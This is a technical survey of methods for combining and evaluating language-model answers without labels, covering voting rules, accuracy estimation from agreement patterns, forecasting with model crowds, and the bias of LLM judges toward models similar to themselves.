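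*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum in training to reduce a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper notes another difficulty: the serum separates honest from dishonest answers less well when two chains reach the same answer for different reasons. It has to assume that this doesn't happen.

### Surprisingly likely answers

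Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, avoided forecasts by using the model's own probabilities. He scored a response r to a question q by

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

where the denominator is the probability of the response after a lone question mark. It measures how likely the model is to produce that text whatever the question is. One of his examples is the question of which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. Suppose that, after the question, Amsterdam has a probability of 0.5 and The Hague 0.3, and after the question mark 0.0010 and 0.0002. Amsterdam is the more probable answer, but its score is 500 and The Hague's is 1,500.

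Goel tested the score on versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 without post-training. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the highest score was up to 24 percentage points more accurate than the standard methods he compared it with. The gain was as high as 70 points in individual categories, though the score didn't help in every category.

TruthfulQA is a favourable test for such a method because its questions are about popular falsehoods. The model also chose from a supplied list, which averaged 7.6 answers, 3.47 of them correct, so a random choice would be right almost half the time. The experiment shows that discounting familiar text can help a model choose among given answers, but it doesn't test whether the method can find the correct answer among the model's own samples.

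The discount can also be based on a measure of popularity from outside the model. Abdallah and colleagues mark down options with many Wikipedia page views, and this helped even when the wrong options were random. On MuSiQue, their method raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 31.2% to 44.4%.

### Frequencies instead of forecasts

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the predictions from past answers. Several models answer the same large set of questions, with the options in random order. The paper counts how often model i gives each answer when model j gives a particular one, and treats this conditional frequency as model j's prediction of model i. The method requires no answer key and no forecasts from the models.

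They then compare three rules. Each gives every answer an "advantage", which is its number of votes minus a benchmark, and returns the answer with the largest advantage:

- Majority voting uses the same benchmark for every answer, the number of voters divided by the number of options.
- The surprisingly popular rule uses the number of votes predicted from the answers that the other models gave.
- The inverse rule uses the number predicted from the answers that the other models did not give.

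Their theorem states that the correct answer's expected advantage is highest under the inverse rule and lowest under the surprisingly popular rule. They conclude that majority voting works better than the surprisingly popular rule for language models, because models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds.

However, the theorem is about the average size of the advantage, and a larger advantage doesn't necessarily make a rule more accurate. Take repeated samples from one model on questions with two options. If any two samples agree on a fraction c of the questions and one answer leads by L votes, its advantages are:

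| Rule | Advantage of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | (1 − c)L |
| Majority vote | L/2 |
| Inverse | cL |

For independent voters who are right 80% of the time, c is 0.68, and the correct answer's expected advantages are 0.19, 0.30 and 0.41 per vote. These advantages follow the order in the theorem, but all three rules return the same answer every time. The same holds with more than two options.

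Conditional frequencies are averages over many questions, so they cannot identify a question on which one model's most common answer is wrong. They would give the same predicted vote for Philadelphia as for Columbia, but the human forecasts were 81% and 42%.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude questions like the Philadelphia one. Ai and colleagues first assume that the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. A more general version lets questions vary in difficulty but still assumes that the correct option is the most likely one on every question, so a large enough vote would always be right.

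### Results with several models

Conditional frequencies can still help when the voters differ in skill. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess at random between two options. On a 2–2 split, the inverse rule picks the answer of the pair that agrees more often across questions, here the two reliable models. The surprisingly popular rule picks the other pair's answer. Across all questions, the inverse rule is always right, majority voting is right 7/8 of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 3/4. With four voters, two options and no preference for either letter, neither the inverse rule nor the surprisingly popular rule can overturn a 3–1 vote.

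If the accuracies x are known, the best rule under the first set of assumptions is to weight each model's vote by

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

where K is the number of options. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.30, one at 70% gets 1.95 and one at 60% gets 1.50, so the two weaker models can outvote the strongest if they agree. Equally accurate voters get equal weights, which is why the paper calls majority voting optimal for repeated samples of one model. In practice, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree.

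They tested the rules on three tasks: choosing the better of two responses (UltraFeedback, 56,380 questions), four-option exam questions (MMLU, 109,820), and predicting whether a mother in an Indian health programme would listen to her next phone message (ARMMAN, 11,785). These are the results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 together:

| Task | Surprisingly popular, % correct | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
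|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.25 | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 88.26 | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 84.60 | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The inverse rule and the estimated weights beat majority voting by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU, the best single model was more accurate than any of the combinations, though a developer would need an answer key to know which model that was.

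The surprisingly popular rule did better against majority voting than the theorem suggests. The researchers tried 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on each task. The rule beat majority voting in 15 combinations on UltraFeedback, 4 on ARMMAN and none on MMLU.

On UltraFeedback, the surprisingly popular rule scored within about 0.1 points of the inverse rule in 15 of the 16 combinations, although in theory the two rules break every 2–2 tie in opposite directions. Position bias is a likely reason. Some of the weaker models favoured one letter, and GPT-3.5 chose A on 76% of the ARMMAN questions. Both rules discount a letter that the models choose too often, so part of their gain over majority voting may come from correcting this bias.

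The most relevant test for outvoted answers uses the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The correct option can have at most two votes on these questions, so majority voting can be right only by breaking a tie. It was right on 17.23% of them, and the inverse rule was right on 18.66%. The estimated weights recovered more correct answers by giving the better models more influence, but they were still right on only 24.79%.

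## Estimating accuracy from agreement patterns alone

Ai and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, which they estimated from how often the models agreed. This estimate doesn't require the correct answers if the models make independent errors. The calculation works for any separate sources that answer the same questions, including people and medical tests.

### Three sources and three agreement rates

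Suppose three sources answer a long list of yes/no questions, with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Assume that each source is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, and that one source's error on a question doesn't change the chance that another errs. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on a fraction

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

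2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a source's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. Three pairs of sources give three equations for three unknown edges. To find the first edge, multiply the two equations that contain it and divide by the one that doesn't:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second sources agree on 0.74 of the questions, the first and third on 0.66, and the second and third on 0.62. The left sides of the three equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first source's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for the second source and 0.7 for the third.

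The calculation needs many questions. With 100, chance typically moves an agreement rate of 62% by about 5 percentage points. If the second and third sources agreed on 57% of questions, the first source's estimated accuracy would be 102%. With 10,000 questions, the rate typically moves by about 0.5 percentage points, and the estimate stays between 89% and 91%.

### The mirror-image solution

0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce exactly the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because two sources that are usually wrong on yes/no questions usually give the same wrong answer. More unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two solutions, so researchers choose between them by assuming that most of the sources are more accurate than chance.

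With more than two options, sources that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers, which helps to distinguish them from sources that are usually right. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that agreement patterns then determine the accuracies even if every source does worse than chance. The proof assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, and that at least three sources have an accuracy different from chance.

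The difference can be small, however. On four-option questions, three sources with an accuracy of 0.4 and three with an accuracy of 0.1 both have pairwise agreement rates of 0.28. Only the rate of three-way agreement differs, at 8.8% for the better sources and 8.2% for the worse ones. An evaluator would need several thousand questions to tell the two groups apart.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

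Now suppose the first two sources share some errors. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but both are wrong on 7% of the questions, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rate rises from 0.74 to 0.84, and the other two agreement rates don't change.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
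| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The estimates are too high for the two sources that share errors and slightly too low for the independent one. If the second source repeated all of the first one's errors, the first source's estimate would be 102%, an impossible value that would reveal a problem, but an estimate of 98% looks plausible.

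Three sources have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, which leaves no extra data to test for shared errors. Four sources have six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, so a test is possible. If their errors are independent, (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) equals (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1), where a₁₂ is the rate at which sources 1 and 2 agree. With a fourth source that is right 60% of the time, both products are 0.038 under independence. The shared errors raise the first product to 0.054, and this mismatch shows that an assumption is wrong.

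This test can't detect an error that all the sources share. Suppose each question has a popular answer, which the three sources give 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, independently of each other. The agreement rates are again 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, and any number of extra sources of this kind would pass the test. But if the popular answer is wrong on 10% of the questions, the true accuracies are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. The calculation still gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because it measures how closely each source follows whatever the sources have in common, whether or not that is correct.

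### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published the best-known general method in 1979, as a way to estimate the error rates of human observers. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the accuracies. In its simplest form, with one accuracy per source, it has four steps:

1. Start with a guess for every source's accuracy, such as 0.7.
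2. For each question, use the current accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies stop changing.

Suppose the first source says yes and the other two say no. If every accuracy estimate starts at 0.7, the probability of yes is 0.3, so the first source gets a credit of 0.3 for the question and the others get 0.7 each. For the three sources with independent errors, the first round gives accuracies of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.72, and later rounds move slowly towards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the estimates start at 0.3 instead, they move towards 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

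The full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, such as how often a source says B when the answer is C. It still assumes that errors are independent given the correct answer, and the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language models that act as judges. It decides which label means "correct" by comparing the solution with the judges' majority vote, so it relies on the majority to rule out the same solution with the labels swapped.

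### Two populations

Hui and Walter solved a similar problem in 1980, when they estimated the accuracy of two imperfect tests for a disease without a perfect test to compare them against. Each test has two unknown rates, its sensitivity (the fraction of sick people it detects) and its specificity (the fraction of healthy people it clears). The prevalence of the disease is a fifth unknown. Giving both tests to one population yields only three independent numbers, because the counts of the four possible pairs of results must add up to the number of people tested.

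They solved this by using a second population with a different prevalence. This adds three numbers and only one unknown, so there are six of each. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) explains how to apply the idea to software that sorts cases into two classes.

For example, suppose two models answer yes/no questions in two subjects, where the correct answer is yes for 20% of the questions in one subject and 60% in the other. A model that is right 90% of the time says yes to 26% of the first set and 58% of the second, a change of 32 points. A model that is right 80% of the time goes from 32% to 56%, a change of 24 points. The ratio of these changes, 4 to 3, is also the ratio of the two models' edges over chance. How often both models say yes provides the remaining information needed to estimate each model's accuracy.

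The method assumes that each source is equally accurate in both populations, which may not hold if the populations are two subjects of different difficulty. It also produces a second, mirror-image solution. In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) give an explicit formula that contains a square root, and they choose the sign that yields plausible probabilities. Sometimes the number under the root is negative and there is no solution.

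With only one population, the evaluator has to supply the missing information. Evans gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy may have drifted since its developers tested it. He starts from expectations consistent with the old test results, then updates them with 150 unlabelled cases. This partly assumes the conclusion, because the old results describe the classifier before any drift. His reported uncertainty also looks too small. His standard deviation for the prevalence is 0.013, but even 150 labelled cases would give a standard deviation of about 0.037.

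### Spectral methods

When most correct answers are no, sources can agree often without using any information about the questions. Suppose three sources each answer no at random 95% of the time, whatever the question. Each pair agrees on 90.5% of the questions, and the formula for three sources gives each one an accuracy of 0.95.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by using covariance, which measures whether two sources agree more often than their separate habits would produce. For the three random sources it is zero. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, independent errors give

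covariance of sources i and j = (1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

where b is the fraction of questions whose answer is yes minus the fraction whose answer is no. Here π is balanced accuracy, the average of a source's accuracy on the two kinds of question. When yes and no are equally common, b is 0 and this is the product rule for agreement rates.

Under the formula, each entry off the diagonal of the covariance table is the product of two numbers from a single list, which has one number per source. Spectral methods use eigenvectors to find the list that best fits all the pairs of sources at once. Jaffe and colleagues then estimate b from the covariances of three sources at a time, and use it to estimate each source's accuracy on each kind of question. Their method needs at least three sources that differ from chance. It also assumes that more than half of the sources do better than chance, because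 reversing the sign of every number in the list leaves the table the same.

For questions with more than two options, their method recovers, for each option, how often each source is right when that option is the correct answer. They prove that comparing sources two at a time can't, in general, recover which wrong answers a source tends to give. In a test on 19,000 telescope records, combining ten classifiers using the estimated accuracies was clearly more accurate than a majority vote.

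### Agreement rates and logical constraints

Answers to related questions can also reveal errors. If one model gives 1936 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1937, at least one of them is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, apply this idea to classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories. Nothing can be both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal, so labels that break either rule must contain an error.

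Platanios had proposed a method in 2014 that used agreement rates and relaxed some of the usual independence assumptions. The 2017 method adds the logical rules and looks for the error rates and correct answers that break the rules as little as possible. On four real datasets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

The rules sometimes also exclude the mirror image, in which every label is reversed. For example, a phrase that no classifier called a city or an animal would become both, which the rules forbid. Where the rules don't exclude the mirror image, Platanios and colleagues add the weak assumption that classifiers are usually right. But the rules only detect errors that cause a contradiction, and a model that consistently gives the wrong opening date doesn't violate any of them.

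### Two training runs

Some experiments estimate accuracy from just two sources. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained two copies of a neural network on separate data and found that they disagreed on about as many new examples as each got wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when both copies learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting point or the order of the examples. These are their results for networks that learned to sort small photographs into ten classes from 10,000 examples:

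| Difference between the two runs | Test error, % | Disagreement, % |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting point | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training data only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting point only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of examples only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

The match between disagreement and error is surprising because two networks with the same error rate could disagree on no examples, or on twice as many as each gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. For example, if the runs are calibrated, then among photos that 80% of runs label as cats and 20% as dogs, 80% really are cats and the rest are dogs. Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these photos. A random run mistakes a cat for a dog on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of them and a dog for a cat on another 16%, so its error rate is also 32%.

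They also tested networks on a different kind of picture from the training data, for example training on photographs and testing on cartoons. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, disagreement still approximately matched error for all but three pairs of picture types: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Disagreement is therefore a promising estimate of accuracy after a change in the data, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which changes it will work for. Checking whether the runs are still calibrated takes labelled examples, which the method is meant to avoid.

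### Why repeated samples don't count as separate sources

The result also holds for two random draws from one calibrated model. If a language model's answer frequencies matched its accuracy, an evaluator could estimate its error rate by asking every question twice and counting how often the answers differ. But the frequencies are often far from the accuracy. In Ding's data on GPQA, gpt-4.1's mean vote share was 0.89, so two of its samples disagreed on at most about 21% of the questions, while a single sample was wrong on about 53%.

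The formula for three sources doesn't give a reliable accuracy estimate when applied to three samples from the same model. Suppose that, on each of 100 yes/no questions, a model gives one answer in 95% of samples and the other in 5%. The more common answer is right on 60 questions and wrong on 40. Any two samples agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula estimates each sample's accuracy at 95%, but the true accuracy is 59%.

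A model's accuracy on yes/no questions can't be estimated from how often its own repeated samples agree, because they agree equally often whether its most common answer is right or wrong. The samples are independent given the question, but these methods assume that errors are independent given only the correct answer. In the example, a sample is wrong 41% of the time overall, but 88% of the time when another sample for the same question is wrong.

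A second model can add information because its most probable answers may differ from the first model's. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. It ranks answers but doesn't estimate accuracy.

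### Tests on language models

Rozza and colleagues applied the simple form of Dawid and Skene's method to nine language models with at most 3 billion parameters. They used 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and estimated the accuracies on half of them without the answers. Each model's weight depended on its estimated accuracy. They compared these weights with equal weights and with weights from an answer key, both for one answer per model and for votes split in proportion to eight samples per model:

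| Weights | One answer per model, % correct | Eight samples per model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Estimated without an answer key | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| From an answer key | 73.0 | 76.2 |

Estimated weights did about as well as weights from an answer key, and with eight samples they beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%. Most of that gain came from the 120 GSM8K problems. On the two largest question sets, the weighted combination matched the best model. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, whose errors were strongly correlated, Dawid and Skene's method gained at most 0.8 points over a plain vote and lost 1.3 points on MNLI.

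Good weights don't require accurate estimates. Rozza and colleagues also tested Ai and colleagues' two methods for estimating accuracy without labels. Both methods ranked the nine models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 with their true accuracies, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points for one method and 10 for the other. Shared errors would have this effect, as in the example of the popular answers. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. Models from different families did so slightly more than models from the same family.

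The mirror-image solution also appeared in practice when each model gave one answer. It gave the strongest models very low accuracies, and a vote based on it was right about 9% of the time. Starting the calculation from accuracies of 0.3 always led to it, and starting from 0.6 never did. It fitted the answers better than the sensible solution in all ten random splits of the data, so a more thorough search for the best fit would have made the result worse.

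The calculation collapsed more often with three models. When it counted a model's eight samples as one piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible trios gave a combined answer at least ten points less accurate than a majority vote. Counting them as eight pieces of evidence prevented this when the calculation began from the usual starting point, but it made the method badly overconfident. With all nine models, its average confidence was 99.1%, while its answers were right 76.9% of the time. A developer can detect most collapses without labels, because the combined answer rarely matches the plurality answer when the calculation collapses.

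Comparing each model's answers with the majority's can work well when the majority is usually right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on reading the direction of symbols on eye charts. How often a model agreed with the majority correlated with its accuracy at 0.998. The best example had 97.2% agreement and 97.0% accuracy, and a much weaker one had 44.2% and 43.0%. However, on a chart where every symbol pointed right, the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

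Agreement can also show which tasks are feasible for models. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three models to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models' agreement rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. Eight settings are few, and the correlation alone isn't enough to calculate accuracy from an agreement rate, but a researcher could use agreement rates to decide where hand-labelling is worth the effort.

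Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others is even simpler, but less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and understates the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend using true answers to correct the error rates for each pair of model and grader.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the accuracy of judges and find the mistakes they share. Their ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only when shared errors were ignored. Even 100 labelled questions are enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 4 points, whereas the label-free estimates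 for the nine small models were 10 to 14 points too high. The labels would also rule out the mirror image.

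## Agreement on questions the evaluator cannot check

A small set of trusted examples helps only if somebody knows the right answers. Sometimes nobody does, because the work takes too long to check, the event has not happened yet, or the question is beyond every available expert.

*Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (2025) recommends agreement between models for such cases. It points out that checking every answer in advanced statistics can be too slow and expensive, and proposes a consensus among several models as a substitute for the missing answer key. The argument for this has three steps:

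1. On questions with known answers, answers with high agreement were usually correct.
2. The new questions are similar in whatever makes agreement go with accuracy.
3. So answers with high agreement on the new questions are usually correct too.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the claim about known answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidate answers, a consensus among models from other families chose better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. The consensus also beat a vote among DeepSeek's own samples by 8.3 points on OlympiadBench, 2.8 on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 on GPQA. But all seven benchmarks have answer keys, so the results don't show whether the same holds for questions without one.

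Even on checkable questions, the error rate of high-agreement answers ranged from at most about 1% for GPT-5 on the law school test to 48% for gpt-4.1 on GPQA. An evaluator has to decide which of these rates applies to her questions.

The share of high-agreement answers that are correct also depends on how often the model is right, which the evaluator doesn't know. If 70% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones have high agreement, then 84% of its high-agreement answers are correct when it gets 60% of the questions right, but only 60% are correct when it gets 30% right.

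The reason a question is hard to check may also make the model more likely to be wrong. If experts have written little about a subject, the training text contains few correct answers to learn from.

When cost is the only obstacle to checking answers, the evaluator can pay experts to check a random sample of her own high-agreement answers, so she doesn't have to assume that the questions are similar. She can't do this for questions that no expert can answer.

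### Transfer to other benchmarks and models

Althoubi compared how well agreement ranked answers on MATH-500 and on four other benchmarks. In seven of eight models, the AUROC was 0.094 to 0.167 lower on the other four. In the eighth, Olmo-3-Think-32B, it was 0.007 higher. Agreement involves no training, so the drop came from the questions and not from overfitting. Lucky guesses probably explain part of it, because two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. The ranking usually remained useful, but less so than an evaluator relying on the MATH-500 result would have expected.

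The calibration of Althoubi's six-signal score also depends on which model family it was trained on. These are the calibration errors for all three families, on the benchmarks that the training didn't use:

| Family used for training | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

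The score trained on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as the score trained on Olmo-3 itself, but the one trained on Gemma-3 was not. An evaluator without the correct answers couldn't tell which case she was in.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting in areas with no convenient way to verify an answer. Across five benchmarks, using 25 times as much compute as a single sample did not consistently improve accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a version of the same study, reports that the models often agreed with each other and often made the same mistakes.

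Both contrast these areas with mathematics and programming, where software can filter out wrong candidates. However, Wang and colleagues found that voting improves accuracy in mathematics without any such filter, so the lack of a checker can't be the whole explanation. Wrong answers to maths problems may vary more. Even when voting doesn't improve accuracy, the vote share can still be useful, so these results are stronger evidence against using voting to choose an answer than against treating low agreement as a warning sign.

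### Forecasts as a test case

Nobody can check a forecast when a model makes it, but the outcome later shows whether it was right. Forecasting is therefore a good test of the argument, provided the model's training text didn't include the outcome.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.2.

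The correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast adds 1/12, so the shared outcome accounts for three quarters of each error's variance. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

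The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On technology questions, the models' average was about 25 points too high. Metaculus users were equally far off on technology before ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that the models learned the bias from what people wrote, though this comparison rests on only 16 questions.

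To control for leaked outcomes, Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The correlation barely changed, at 0.78. But this filter also removes questions that the models could have forecast well without seeing the outcome, and it keeps any question whose outcome leaked to only one or two models.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) controlled more strictly for leaked answers. Of its 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, 94 resolved after the training data of all 15 models ended. All 11 models that could be compared were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions resolved before their training data ended, so leaks clearly mattered on those questions.

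On the 94 clean questions, the simple average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Its AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance.

Douven also trained two methods to weight the models, using 160 earlier questions. On the clean questions, a logistic regression scored 0.241 and a small neural network 0.264. Both beat the simple average and every individual model, which Douven attributes to combining models with different errors. However, only the regression beat a constant 50% forecast, and only slightly. Part of the improvement may come from making less extreme forecasts, since a formula that uses just two models and can only give values between 27% and 73% scored 0.243.

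The human market was far more accurate. On the 208 questions in the main set, each model's Brier score was 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price on the date the model's training data ended. Leaked outcomes can't explain this gap, because they would have helped the models.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) avoided leaks by collecting forecasts before the events took place. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, forecast the group winners and knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup, 44 events in all. They first answered separately and then discussed each event in groups of three. The average of the groups' forecasts was more accurate than the average of the separate ones on 31 of the 44 events. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a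 real-money prediction market.

This is a much better result than Douven's, and the difference in questions may explain why. The market's favourite won 35 of the 44 events, and the strength of football teams changes slowly, so a model with year-old information can still forecast well. Douven's questions included current events and politics, and resolved yes about half the time. With only 44 events, the World Cup test could also have missed a modest difference from the market.

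The best model depended on the task. Gemini alone beat the discussion groups on the World Cup, but it was the weakest of the three at reviewing conference papers and at detecting sabotage by an AI agent. An evaluator who chose which model to trust by its results on one kind of question could therefore have chosen badly for another.

Agreement after a discussion also differs from agreement between separate answers. The researchers told the groups to try to reach consensus, and all 600 groups that reviewed papers did so, which means their agreement couldn't show which questions were doubtful. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either of the tasks where the researchers tried them.

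Neither Spiro nor Douven reports how accurate the models were on the questions where their forecasts were closest together, which is the figure an evaluator would most need.

### Judges that favour similar models

An evaluator could have another model judge the answers instead of counting votes. Without an answer key, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge, so its approval is another form of agreement.

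Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity by

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the probability that two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. c_exp is the probability expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.6, c_exp is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 0.41. If they actually pick the same option 60% of the time, κ is 0.32. Independent models would score 0.

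Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Across all the models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that this doesn't establish cause. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

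They also compared 130 models on public leaderboard data and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If this trend continues, a second model will be less likely to catch the errors that remain, so its approval will be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend too.

### Disagreement as a screen for errors

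On these questions, comparing samples is most useful for finding disagreements. If a question has one correct answer and two samples give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not the question resembles any that the evaluator can check.

The same reasoning applies to a whole set of questions. A model's samples can't be right more often than the average vote share of the most common answer. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, this limit means that at least 11% of the samples were wrong. About 53% actually were, so the limit is valid but gives a minimum far below the actual error rate.

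Disagreement between samples proves an error only if the answers contradict each other, rather than just using different words. It proves less about forecasts, because forecasts of 30% and 60% for the same event can both be reasonable if they rest on different information.

Flagging answers with low agreement is useful even when nobody can settle the flagged questions. The evaluator can postpone a decision that depends on them, collect more evidence, or save her experts' time for them. This screen catches fewer errors when wrong answers have high agreement more often. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. If 70% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones have high agreement, the screen flags 50 answers and catches 32 of the 40 errors. If 70% of the wrong answers also have high agreement, it flags 30 answers and catches only 12 errors. The evaluator sees the number of flags but not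 the number of errors, and fewer flags could also mean that the model is more accurate.

### Telling shared truth from shared error

Models may agree because an answer is true or because they share a mistake. To tell which, an evaluator needs an observation that would differ between the two cases. More samples won't provide one, and neither will more models trained on similar text. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement patterns don't help either, because they assume that most sources do better than chance, and the evaluator doesn't know whether that is true here.

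Some answers have consequences that are easier to check than the answer itself. If several models agree on how far a new bridge will sink into the ground over 20 years, their calculations also imply how far it should sink in the first year, which engineers can measure. Suppose the evaluator initially gives the answer a 50% chance of being true. If the models would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, their agreement raises that probability only to 60%. If the first-year measurement would match 95% of the time for a true answer and 20% of the time for a false one, a match then raises the probability from 60% to 88%.

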